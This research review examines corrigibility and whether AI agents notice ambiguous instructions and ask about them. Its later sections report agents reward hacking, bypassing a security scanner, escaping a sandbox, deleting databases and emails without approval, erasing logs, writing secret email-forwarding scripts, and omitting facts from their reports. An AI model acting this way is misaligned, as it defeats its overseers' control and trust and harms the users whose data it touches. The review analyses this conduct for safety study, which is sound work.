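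The 10% chance of a sign error is invented, so the example doesn't show how common such faults would be. Carey argues that an off switch is meant for cases where other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those precautions having worked. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

### Asking as a standing disposition

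All this suggests designing a system to ask regardless of what it expects to learn. Filan told Hadfield-Menell that he would be happier with "uncalculated deference", in which a robot does as he says even when it thinks he is wrong. The preferences about process that Christiano describes would have a similar effect. A system that asks because its user wants to be consulted will keep asking even after it has learned everything else about her, which avoids the problem of fully updated deference.

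*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that such a disposition can't come from an ordinary reward. It presents a proof that if a system can shut down or rewire itself to receive permanently higher rewards, no single reward, added up over time, can make it meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The system consults the reward for its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out some actions.

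Ranking safety rewards strictly above the task reward has an obvious drawback, because no benefit to the task, however large, can outweigh a small gain on a safety reward. If one of the safety rewards favoured asking even slightly, the system would ask about everything. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who has stopped paying attention. By the time she works out what is happening on the road, the car would have done better to act on its own best guess than on her instructions.

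The figures from the start of the section give a rough idea of when a system should always ask. At 99.9% confidence, acting is worth 9.79 and asking is worth 8, so a system that always asks loses 1.79 each time. But if the system's confidence is badly wrong and it is right only 90% of the time, acting is worth −11, and asking is better by 19. Designers who think there is more than about a 9% chance of such a fault should prefer the system that always asks. Hadfield-Menell reaches a similar view by a different argument. He told Filan that the choice depends on how well designers think they have identified the features that matter, and that where they are unsure, general deference is the best strategy for at least a long initial period.

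The disposition to ask also has to govern how the system plans. A system that always asks before acting on an ambiguous instruction, but is otherwise free to plan, could arrange things so that its instructions never look ambiguous, much as Carey's faulty system gets around its off switch. Christiano's version deals with this in principle, since the user would object to that too. But if developers teach the disposition by example, any example in which the user is watching fits both "consult her before doing anything she might object to" and "consult her when she would otherwise find out".

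### Robots that ask about what a demonstration left out

Roboticists have tried some of this on a small scale. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns from people's demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A person may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. Her movements are the same whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

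The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup's angle hardly changes, the person was probably controlling it, but if the distance to the laptop varies widely, she probably wasn't controlling that. To judge what counts as wide, the researchers simulate robots that do and don't account for each feature, then calculate which set of neglected features best explains the variation they see. For example, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. It then relies more on the new demonstrations to learn about the laptop and more on the old ones for everything else.

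In simulation, this method recovered the intended reward faster than asking about random features, and nearly matched a version that the researchers had told which features to ask about. It also worked when they added an irrelevant apple, bowl, fork and marker, after a language model, GPT-5.2, had removed features that a typical person wouldn't care about. This partly answers Soares's example of a learner that asks about wind before brains, though the method relies on a model of people, as Christiano would expect.

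The results with people were less clear. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without comment, showed them its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. Much of the difference came from the weighting, and when the researchers applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Nearly all participants still said they had concentrated on the feature when the robot named it, whereas those who had only watched the robot often picked the wrong one. Naming the feature didn't make the work feel any easier, and as many participants preferred watching the robot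 as preferred being told the feature.

The researchers supplied the correct feature in that test, so it shows how people respond to a good question, not whether the robot can find one. The robot can also ask only about features on a list that somebody has written for it. It doesn't weigh the inconvenience of a question against the consequences of a mistake. Merker and colleagues programmed it to ask about whatever the calculation flags, so its motivation to ask was never in doubt.

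## Do language models notice ambiguity and ask about it?

Merker and colleagues programmed their robot to ask, but a general-purpose chatbot has to decide whether to ask. Researchers can separate capability from motivation by giving a model an ambiguous request to see whether it asks, then separately asking it whether the same request is ambiguous. A model that fails both tests probably can't detect the ambiguity. If it detects the ambiguity only when told to look for it, it has the capability, and whatever keeps it from asking counts as motivation in this dispute, even if that is only a habit left by training.

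*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones, which may have only one reading but lack a fact about the case, such as a patient's age. The experiments cover both kinds. Christiano's argument is about ambiguous requests, but many tests of AI agents mix the two.

### Noticing

Much of this research uses AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of questions that people typed into Google. Annotators marked the ambiguous ones and wrote a clearer version for each possible meaning. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

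*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested 1,000 of these questions on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, all a generation or more behind today's best. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the 575 ambiguous ones, but some also flagged more than 60% of the 425 clear ones. A model that flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones can hardly tell them apart. GPT-4 erred in the other direction, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

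A model's internal activity may contain more information about ambiguity than its verdicts do. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect ambiguous questions from a model's activity before it began to answer. They tested three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). After training on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, the probes classified 90.7–97.1% of 2,000 new ones correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the information was in a few neurons, sometimes only one. When the researchers altered those neurons' activity, the models answered ambiguous questions directly less often and more often declined or asked for clarification.

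This suggests that the models represent something related to ambiguity and that it can affect their behavior. But the clear questions contained extra details such as dates and places, so the probes may partly have detected those details. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a method that makes small changes to a question and uses the model's reaction to judge whether the question is ambiguous. The method doesn't always need access to the model's internals, and it distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than methods that compare several sampled answers.

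### Predicting what a user meant

A model that notices two readings may still be able to guess which one the user meant. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much a model gains from being told the intended reading. They gave GPT-3 questions from AmbigQA and took the original annotators' answers as a sample of what people usually mean. GPT-3 gave the intended answer 51.8% of the time without clarification and 61.8% when it saw a clarifying question and the user's reply. So not knowing the reading lowered its score by about 10 points, and most of its other errors had a different cause, such as not knowing the answer.

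When Zhang and Choi gave every reading equal weight, however rare, GPT-3 scored only 22.7% without clarification. The low score is partly inevitable, because one answer can't fit several readings. But GPT-3 did better on common readings, which a model picking at random would not have done, and this suggests that it tended to choose what people usually mean. That strategy fails when no reading is more common than the others. On English sentences with two equally likely French translations, GPT-3 scored 50% without clarification and 85.8% with it.

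Zhang and Choi also proposed a way to decide when to ask, called INTENT-SIM. The model simulates several exchanges in which users clarify the request, then measures how much their intentions vary using entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of simulated users who want reading *i*. If 97% of them would call a picture a tank, as with the tank under cloud, *H* is about 0.19 bits and there is little reason to ask. The wooden decoy, with its split of 55% to 45%, gives about 0.99 bits, almost the maximum for two readings. INTENT-SIM did better than the alternatives in four of six combinations of model and task. It is close to what Christiano described, since the model uses its own predictions of people to find the cases where those predictions are uncertain.

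GPT-3 and the Llama 2 models in the same study are several generations old, and the test concerned what people usually mean, not what one particular user meant. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether current models can work out what a particular user meant. Its 100 tasks were based on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A model received an incomplete request and questioned a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna until the model was ready to start. It then answered about five questions on what the client wanted. In a separate run, the model built the software without seeing those questions, so it couldn't use them as hints.

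GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions about the client's wishes, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%, and its software passed every test in 63. The instructions told the models to clarify the important details before starting, so the results measure what the models can find out when told to ask. The results don't measure whether the models would have asked without that instruction, or how well they would have guessed without the client's replies.

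### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie ran both halves of the test described above. When they gave the same ten models the same questions to answer, the models almost always answered without asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, but only for about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia, although a passage about one film of *Annie* doesn't show that the user meant that film.

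The models flagged most ambiguous questions but asked about hardly any, as we would expect if capability isn't the main obstacle. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer the question, which gave even a model motivated to do what the user meant a reason not to ask. Some models also called most clear questions ambiguous, so their verdicts may partly reflect a tendency to agree when someone suggests that a question might be ambiguous.

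In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) largely avoided the first problem by telling models that a task might lack information and that they should abstain if it did. Abstaining could mean declining, hedging or asking for the missing fact. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. Some of the tasks were school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed.

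The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept reasoning and often answered anyway. All of them did worse at abstaining than at answering, and worse than a group of 83 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the people only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" and had seen examples of each.

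In four of six model families, the versions trained to follow instructions, without extra reasoning training, were better at abstaining than at answering. Reasoning training seems to have reversed this. Such training usually rewards a correct final answer, which a model doesn't give when it stops to ask for a missing number. The versions may differ in other ways, but the written reasoning makes it unlikely that the reasoning-trained models simply failed to notice that information was missing.

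Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took situations from the middle of simulated household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The models could still see what had happened so far, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to ask. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, took an action in 81.3% of its responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in the science tasks and 94.6% in the shopping tasks. It asked about the task in the rest. In some responses across the study, models acknowledged that the task was missing and still acted.

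Some of these actions may have been reasonable guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in household situations where the history suggested an obvious next step, compared with 28.9% where it still had to choose between options. If the history shows someone carrying a book to a shelf, for example, putting it there is probably right. But the user might have wanted the book on the desk, and asking would have settled it.

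Liu and colleagues also trained seven smaller models to imitate recorded actions. As training went on, the models paid less attention to the task description and more to the current situation. A model can often predict the next recorded action from the situation alone, so this training does little to teach it to check what the user wanted. Acting without asking could therefore come from imitation as well as from people's ratings.

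A low rate of asking isn't always a fault. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in dialogues where one participant gives another instructions. The models sometimes asked about ambiguous references, but people rarely did, instead acting on an assumption and dealing with any confusion later.

### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

Guessing is more dangerous when a system can delete things. In 2026, a coding agent working for the company PocketOS reportedly deleted its live database and backups, though the user had meant the agent to work only in a test environment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident and tests agents on 69 routine operations of this sort, such as deleting an old branch of a project's code. It uses 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly the instruction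 states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

The agents ran without anyone confirming their actions. Each combined a model with a harness, the program that passes information to the model and carries out its commands. The models all came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. An agent "overstepped" if it changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary.

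| Model | Harness | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked, and it both succeeded and overstepped the most. A developer who counted only successes would prefer it.

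The agents' actions were correct 67.9% of the time when the instruction named a unique target, but only 8.6% of the time with the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" where several things were old. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain. They responded much less to the possible damage, acting on 65.5% of instructions where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% where it would spread to shared or live systems. A system that weighed the value of an answer, as in the decision theory of asking, should become more cautious as mistakes become more harmful. Either these agents didn't recognise the danger or it had little influence on what they did.

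The harness also affected how often Codex-5.1-mini asked. It asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking. The model was the same in both harnesses, so an inability to see ambiguity can't fully explain its low rate in OpenCode.

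In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with more recent models. They ran GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models 20,160 times across four harnesses, on tasks with ambiguous or missing information. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. Agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

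The newest models still ask clarifying questions fairly rarely. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

On tasks that involved taking action, agents asked questions in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. In the first group, they mostly asked for confirmation. So the agents could adapt to a preference about how they worked, as Christiano hoped, at least when the user stated it. However, confirming a plan is easier than noticing what the user forgot to say.

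Developers also have a reason to discourage interruptions. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly in response to this. These requests aren't questions about what the user meant, but they show how routine approval can become.

### Questions that miss what matters

Other results suggest that models often lack the capability to ask good questions. *PersonaCUABench* analyzes 609 questions that agents asked. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Making these agents more inclined to ask would not help much.

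Even a relevant question didn't always lead to the right result. On the information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times and eventually met it in 10 of those cases (30%). They met 61% of the same requirements when they worked from the original version of the request. Agents tend to ask more on harder tasks, so this gap doesn't show that asking did harm. Across runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five did worse.

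A count of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a system handles ambiguity. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that those questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent asks ten questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and together they resolve two of the gaps. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and Ask-F1 is about 0.44. If the agent asked another twenty questions, all irrelevant, precision would drop to about 0.13 and Ask-F1 to about 0.21. An agent that asked nothing would resolve no gaps and get no credit.

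Some missing information is hard for an agent to notice. In one condition, Huang and colleagues removed any mention of restrictions from the instructions, such as a ban on opening files with private information. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a restriction in every task they finished. A missing goal was easier to notice, because the agent could see that it didn't know what to produce.

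Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the fully specified task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume that one question would have brought back all the missing information. It is also unclear how many of the restrictions a careful person would have guessed.

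Ji and colleagues found a related problem with instructions that were vague about the intended action. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked for clarification more often as the action became less clear, in up to 63.1% of runs, but the rate fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. They suggest that an agent facing several old branches can easily ask which one the user means, while a very vague request gives it nothing definite to ask about. If so, some of what looks like unwillingness to ask is difficulty forming a question.

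### How ratings could discourage questions

Several researchers think that training chatbots on people's ratings teaches the chatbots not to ask clarifying questions. Raters usually judge only the next reply in a conversation, so they rarely see what a question would have led to. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that raters may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even when the answer is wrong.

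Suppose ten raters each ask who won the football championship. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. One reply names the American football champion, and another asks which sport they mean. If the raters judge these replies immediately, the six who got their answer will prefer the direct reply, so it wins by at least 6 to 4. If they instead wait until they have answered the clarifying question and the model has replied again, the clarifying question rates higher, because it leads to the right answer for all ten raters and the direct reply for only six.

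In the first case, training would make the model less likely to ask without affecting its ability to see that "football" has two meanings. This would explain Su and Cardie's results, and they suggest something similar but didn't test it. A direct test would count the questions a model asks about the same requests before and after training on ratings. None of the experiments described here did this. The closest is the comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues, which concerns training in reasoning, not training on people's ratings.

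### Training models to ask

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried the second way of rating. For each question, they simulated several users who wanted different answers. If the model asked for clarification, each simulated user replied and the model answered again. They then scored the original response by how many users got the answer they wanted. When asking and answering directly scored the same, they preferred the direct answer, so the model gained nothing from asking when every user meant the same thing.

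They trained three models that are now old, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After learning from examples of both questions and direct answers, Llama 2 asked a question about 12% of the time. Training on the later turns raised that to about 56%, and raised its F1 score for matching the answers users wanted from 21.3 to 24.3. Llama 3's score rose less, from 28.2 to 29.1.

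In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues used models that always asked a question, so only the quality of the questions could differ. They trained one set with a standard reward model, which had learned from ratings of single replies, and another with scores from later turns. The second set did better by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This supports the view that immediate ratings are a poor measure of how useful a question is, though it can't show that such ratings make models ask less often.

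The training had less effect on noticing ambiguity. The Llama 2 model's choice between asking and answering agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices that asked equally often. About 60% of the test questions were ambiguous, so always asking would have agreed more often. The model had learned to ask much more often without learning to detect ambiguity much better. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct, which matters more to a user.

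Tsvilodub and colleagues instead trained models with a reward for correct final responses and a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether crucial information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and shortened their reasoning by 44%, without much loss in answering performance. These models already tended to notice missing information early, so the training mostly changed what they did next. However, about 60% of the training examples were unanswerable and the tests came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned to expect such tasks.

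An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026), a more recent method, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods in the comparison led to similar rates of asking but noticeably worse judgement about when to ask.

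## Cases where models could state the intended task and did something else

An agent can know what the user wants and still do something else. The best-documented examples are cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. If the system understood what its designers meant and pursued the score anyway, its failure is one of motivation in Christiano's sense. Showing this requires evidence of what the system understood when it acted, and many of the known cases provide less of that evidence than they seem to.

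### Admissions after the fact

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported reward hacking by recent models, including OpenAI's o3. According to *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), METR found that models interfered with the clock that a scoring program relied on. A program scored for speed could then appear faster than it was. When METR asked o3 whether conduct like this matched its designers' intentions, o3 said no. METR also tried instructions meant to prevent cheating, but these helped only in narrow settings, according to *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026).

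o3's answer shows that it could predict what its designers would say, and that is all Christiano's argument requires of it. The answer doesn't show that o3 made this prediction while it was working. Someone who absent-mindedly takes a short cut through a private garden can also say afterwards that the owner would object. A habit of not checking would still be a failure of motivation, but it may need a different remedy from a tendency to check and go ahead anyway.

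A later admission can also be wrong. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but when it worked on her much larger real inbox, it began deleting messages. Her rule had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory when it compressed all that mail. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just reminded it of the rule, so its answer is poor evidence of what it had in memory when it deleted the messages.

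### How much of a score is cheating

A year after its report on o3, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating:

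| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. They show how poorly a score can reflect performance on the intended task, but they are little evidence of what the model knew. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows, and a model might exploit a bug without realising that anyone objects. METR also believes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

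The incidents OpenAI shared with METR are more informative. In some of them, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. It would have had little reason to do so unless it expected somebody to object.

### Reasons recorded before the act

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers have a record of it without having to question the model afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unaided for long periods. While solving a problem, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for and stated in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

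The model therefore knew that it was bypassing a control, but it gave the same explanation in its comments to the user. If it had expected the user to object, it would have had a reason to keep quiet, so it may have believed that the user would accept the bypass.

A June 2026 case is closer to what Christiano's critics would want to see. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, a research model needed tokens for a test version of a blockchain and couldn't get them in the usual way. It found someone's account that it could open using publicly known credentials. The model questioned whether using the funds was ethical, decided that they were worthless and effectively abandoned, and spent some. Its final report didn't say where the tokens had come from.

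The model noticed the question before it acted but answered it without asking anyone. The tokens had no monetary value, so it may have made an honest mistake about what people would accept, like the system that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The omission from its report is some evidence against this reading, but summaries leave things out for many reasons.

The largest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing whether agents could work out for themselves how to exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' actions and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned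 message board. Within four hours agents had a method of cheating that worked throughout the test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents weren't trying to do the task as intended. Some tried to erase or alter the record of their work so that the scoring program wouldn't detect the cheating, and their reasoning was highly explicit about this. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. An agent that tries to hide how it got an answer must have some idea of the rule that makes the answer invalid. The agents' reasoning is much better evidence of this than a later admission, because they wrote it while they were acting on it.

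It is less clear that the agents were thinking about what OpenAI's staff wanted. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. In a hacking test, an agent might regard the scorer as another system to beat. But at least one agent refused to take part after reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious, so an agent in that situation could recognise that something was wrong. This doesn't prove that the others did.

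### Instructions that conflict or get lost

OpenAI's long-running model also published its work against instructions. For a public contest, it had found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's rules called for posting them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a way out of the restricted environment meant to prevent this.

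The two instructions did conflict, so the model might have misjudged which had priority. That is a weak excuse, because "only" strongly suggests that the model shouldn't post anywhere else, and the restrictions were a further sign that OpenAI didn't want the results made public. Earlier models faced the same conflict and also tried to reach GitHub, but gave up when they couldn't. The new model's misreading of the instructions may therefore not be new. The difference was that it was more persistent and skilled.

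Forgetting explains other cases better. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept the long-running model's behavior acceptable for longer. To the extent that this training worked, the earlier failures came from a lack of capability, because a model can't follow an instruction it no longer remembers. Forgetting doesn't explain the disguised credential well, though, because the model mentioned the scanner while getting around it.

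Ambiguity can't fully explain an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent whose working context had been reset wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. A lost instruction might explain why an agent would break a rule, but not why it would start on something nobody had asked for. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't certain.

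In some incidents the agent may have been wrong about the facts. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which worked around restrictions, from models at Google, Meta and Anthropic that reached real computer systems during tests. Those three companies blamed people for misconfiguring the test environments and leaving them connected to the internet. A model that is told to attack a practice target and mistakes a real company for one hasn't knowingly departed from the task.

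In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's standard on either point. The report describes what the model did, not what it had worked out beforehand, so it is weaker evidence about motivation than the recorded reasoning from the Hugging Face incident.

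Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was difficult to train a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. This resembles an inductive ambiguity. If training rewards an agent for getting past broken tools and missing files, the training examples fit both "get past accidental obstacles" and "get past whatever is in the way", which differ only when somebody has put the obstacle there on purpose.

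Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling gaps in its instructions. This seems right when an agent chooses an unexpected route, but it is less convincing once a control has blocked that route, because the block is evidence of what people want.

### Changing what the instructions forbid

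Experiments can test the role of ambiguity more directly by giving agents the same task with and without a rule against a shortcut. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut in 60% of runs without the rule. If it didn't know anyone minded, a clear rule should bring the rate close to zero. If the rate barely changes, ambiguity wasn't the main cause. A large fall is harder to interpret, because an agent might know its designers would object and still avoid only what they explicitly forbid.

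Zhong and colleagues used coding tasks with tests that contradict the description, so any program that passes must violate the description. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of the tests requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Under two loosely worded sets of instructions, GPT-5 and o3 each produced programs that passed more than 85% of the time. With instructions to stop and explain any test that contradicted the description, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

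GPT-5 was the same model throughout, so it can't have lacked the ability to follow the description. But the strict instructions also told it to look for faulty tests. Besides making clear what to do about conflicts, they may have led it to notice some that it would otherwise have treated as ordinary bugs.

The wording mattered much less on harder tasks involving several files. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones, and Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55% to 50%. The strict instructions left little doubt about what people wanted, so ambiguity can hardly explain the remaining cases, though the setup may explain some of them. Agents had instructions to stop if they found a contradiction, but the setup kept reporting their failures and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a problem for a human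 and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Ending the run also removes later chances to cheat, which probably accounts for part of the fall.

Prasad and colleagues studied shortcuts that agents were free to ignore. In one task, an agent must predict a number for each row of a table. Several rows come from the same source, such as one device, and each source adds its own fixed amount to the number. If the measurements in a row point to 10 and its device always adds 4, an agent can get close to 14 by looking up earlier rows from that device. This works on the public test, which uses the same devices, but fails on a hidden test with new ones.

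Without further instructions, this is a real ambiguity. The agent's instructions described the goal simply as getting the lowest error, and someone who expected to keep the same devices might welcome the lookup. Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with a rule warning against shortcuts of this kind. The table gives the share of runs, over three types of task, in which two AI judges found reward hacking:

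| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The rule lowered the rate of shortcuts by only 6.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 accounts for most of that drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts more often with the rule than without it. So for most of these models, uncertainty about whether the shortcut was allowed can't have been the main reason for taking it.

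Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason either. In a further test, Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it, which should have reminded them of the issue. Reward hacking occurred in 40 of 71 runs with this step and 35 of 63 without it, about 56% in each case.

Another AI judge looked for signs of awareness in runs where both of the original judges had found reward hacking. It found them in 88–100% of these runs for six of the seven models. These figures don't prove that the models knew better, because the judge also counted runs in which a model merely named the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cases and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. The cases where a model questioned the shortcut best fit a model that knew what people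 wanted and did something else. In many of the rest, a model may have understood the shortcut without considering whether anyone would object.

The judges' definition of reward hacking also covered solutions that came to fit the public test through ordinary trial and error, with no intention to cheat. The agents also had orders never to pause and ask a human anything, so a model that doubted the shortcut could have avoided it but couldn't have asked a clarifying question without disobeying.

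A small preliminary test by Prasad and colleagues gave a different result. Agents had to train a small language model to do well on a coding benchmark, under rules that included a ban on training it on the test questions. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the full rules, but in four of the five runs without the explicit prohibitions. The runs also differed in length and in which small model the agents trained, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that agents sometimes follow a rule only when it is stated, even though most of them could probably guess that training on the test questions defeats the purpose of a test.

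### Rewards and failure

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found a likely source of such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received full reward, so training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that similar cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident. Bensinger had warned that training may leave a wrong goal uncorrected, but here it directly rewarded the wrong behaviour. OpenAI notes that it is difficult to draw the boundary between cheating and acceptable problem-solving, because people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

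After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the infrastructure around the test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. An inability to understand the task probably doesn't explain so large a difference in the same model. But the comparison changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether the model better understood what OpenAI allowed or was just more inclined to respect those limits.

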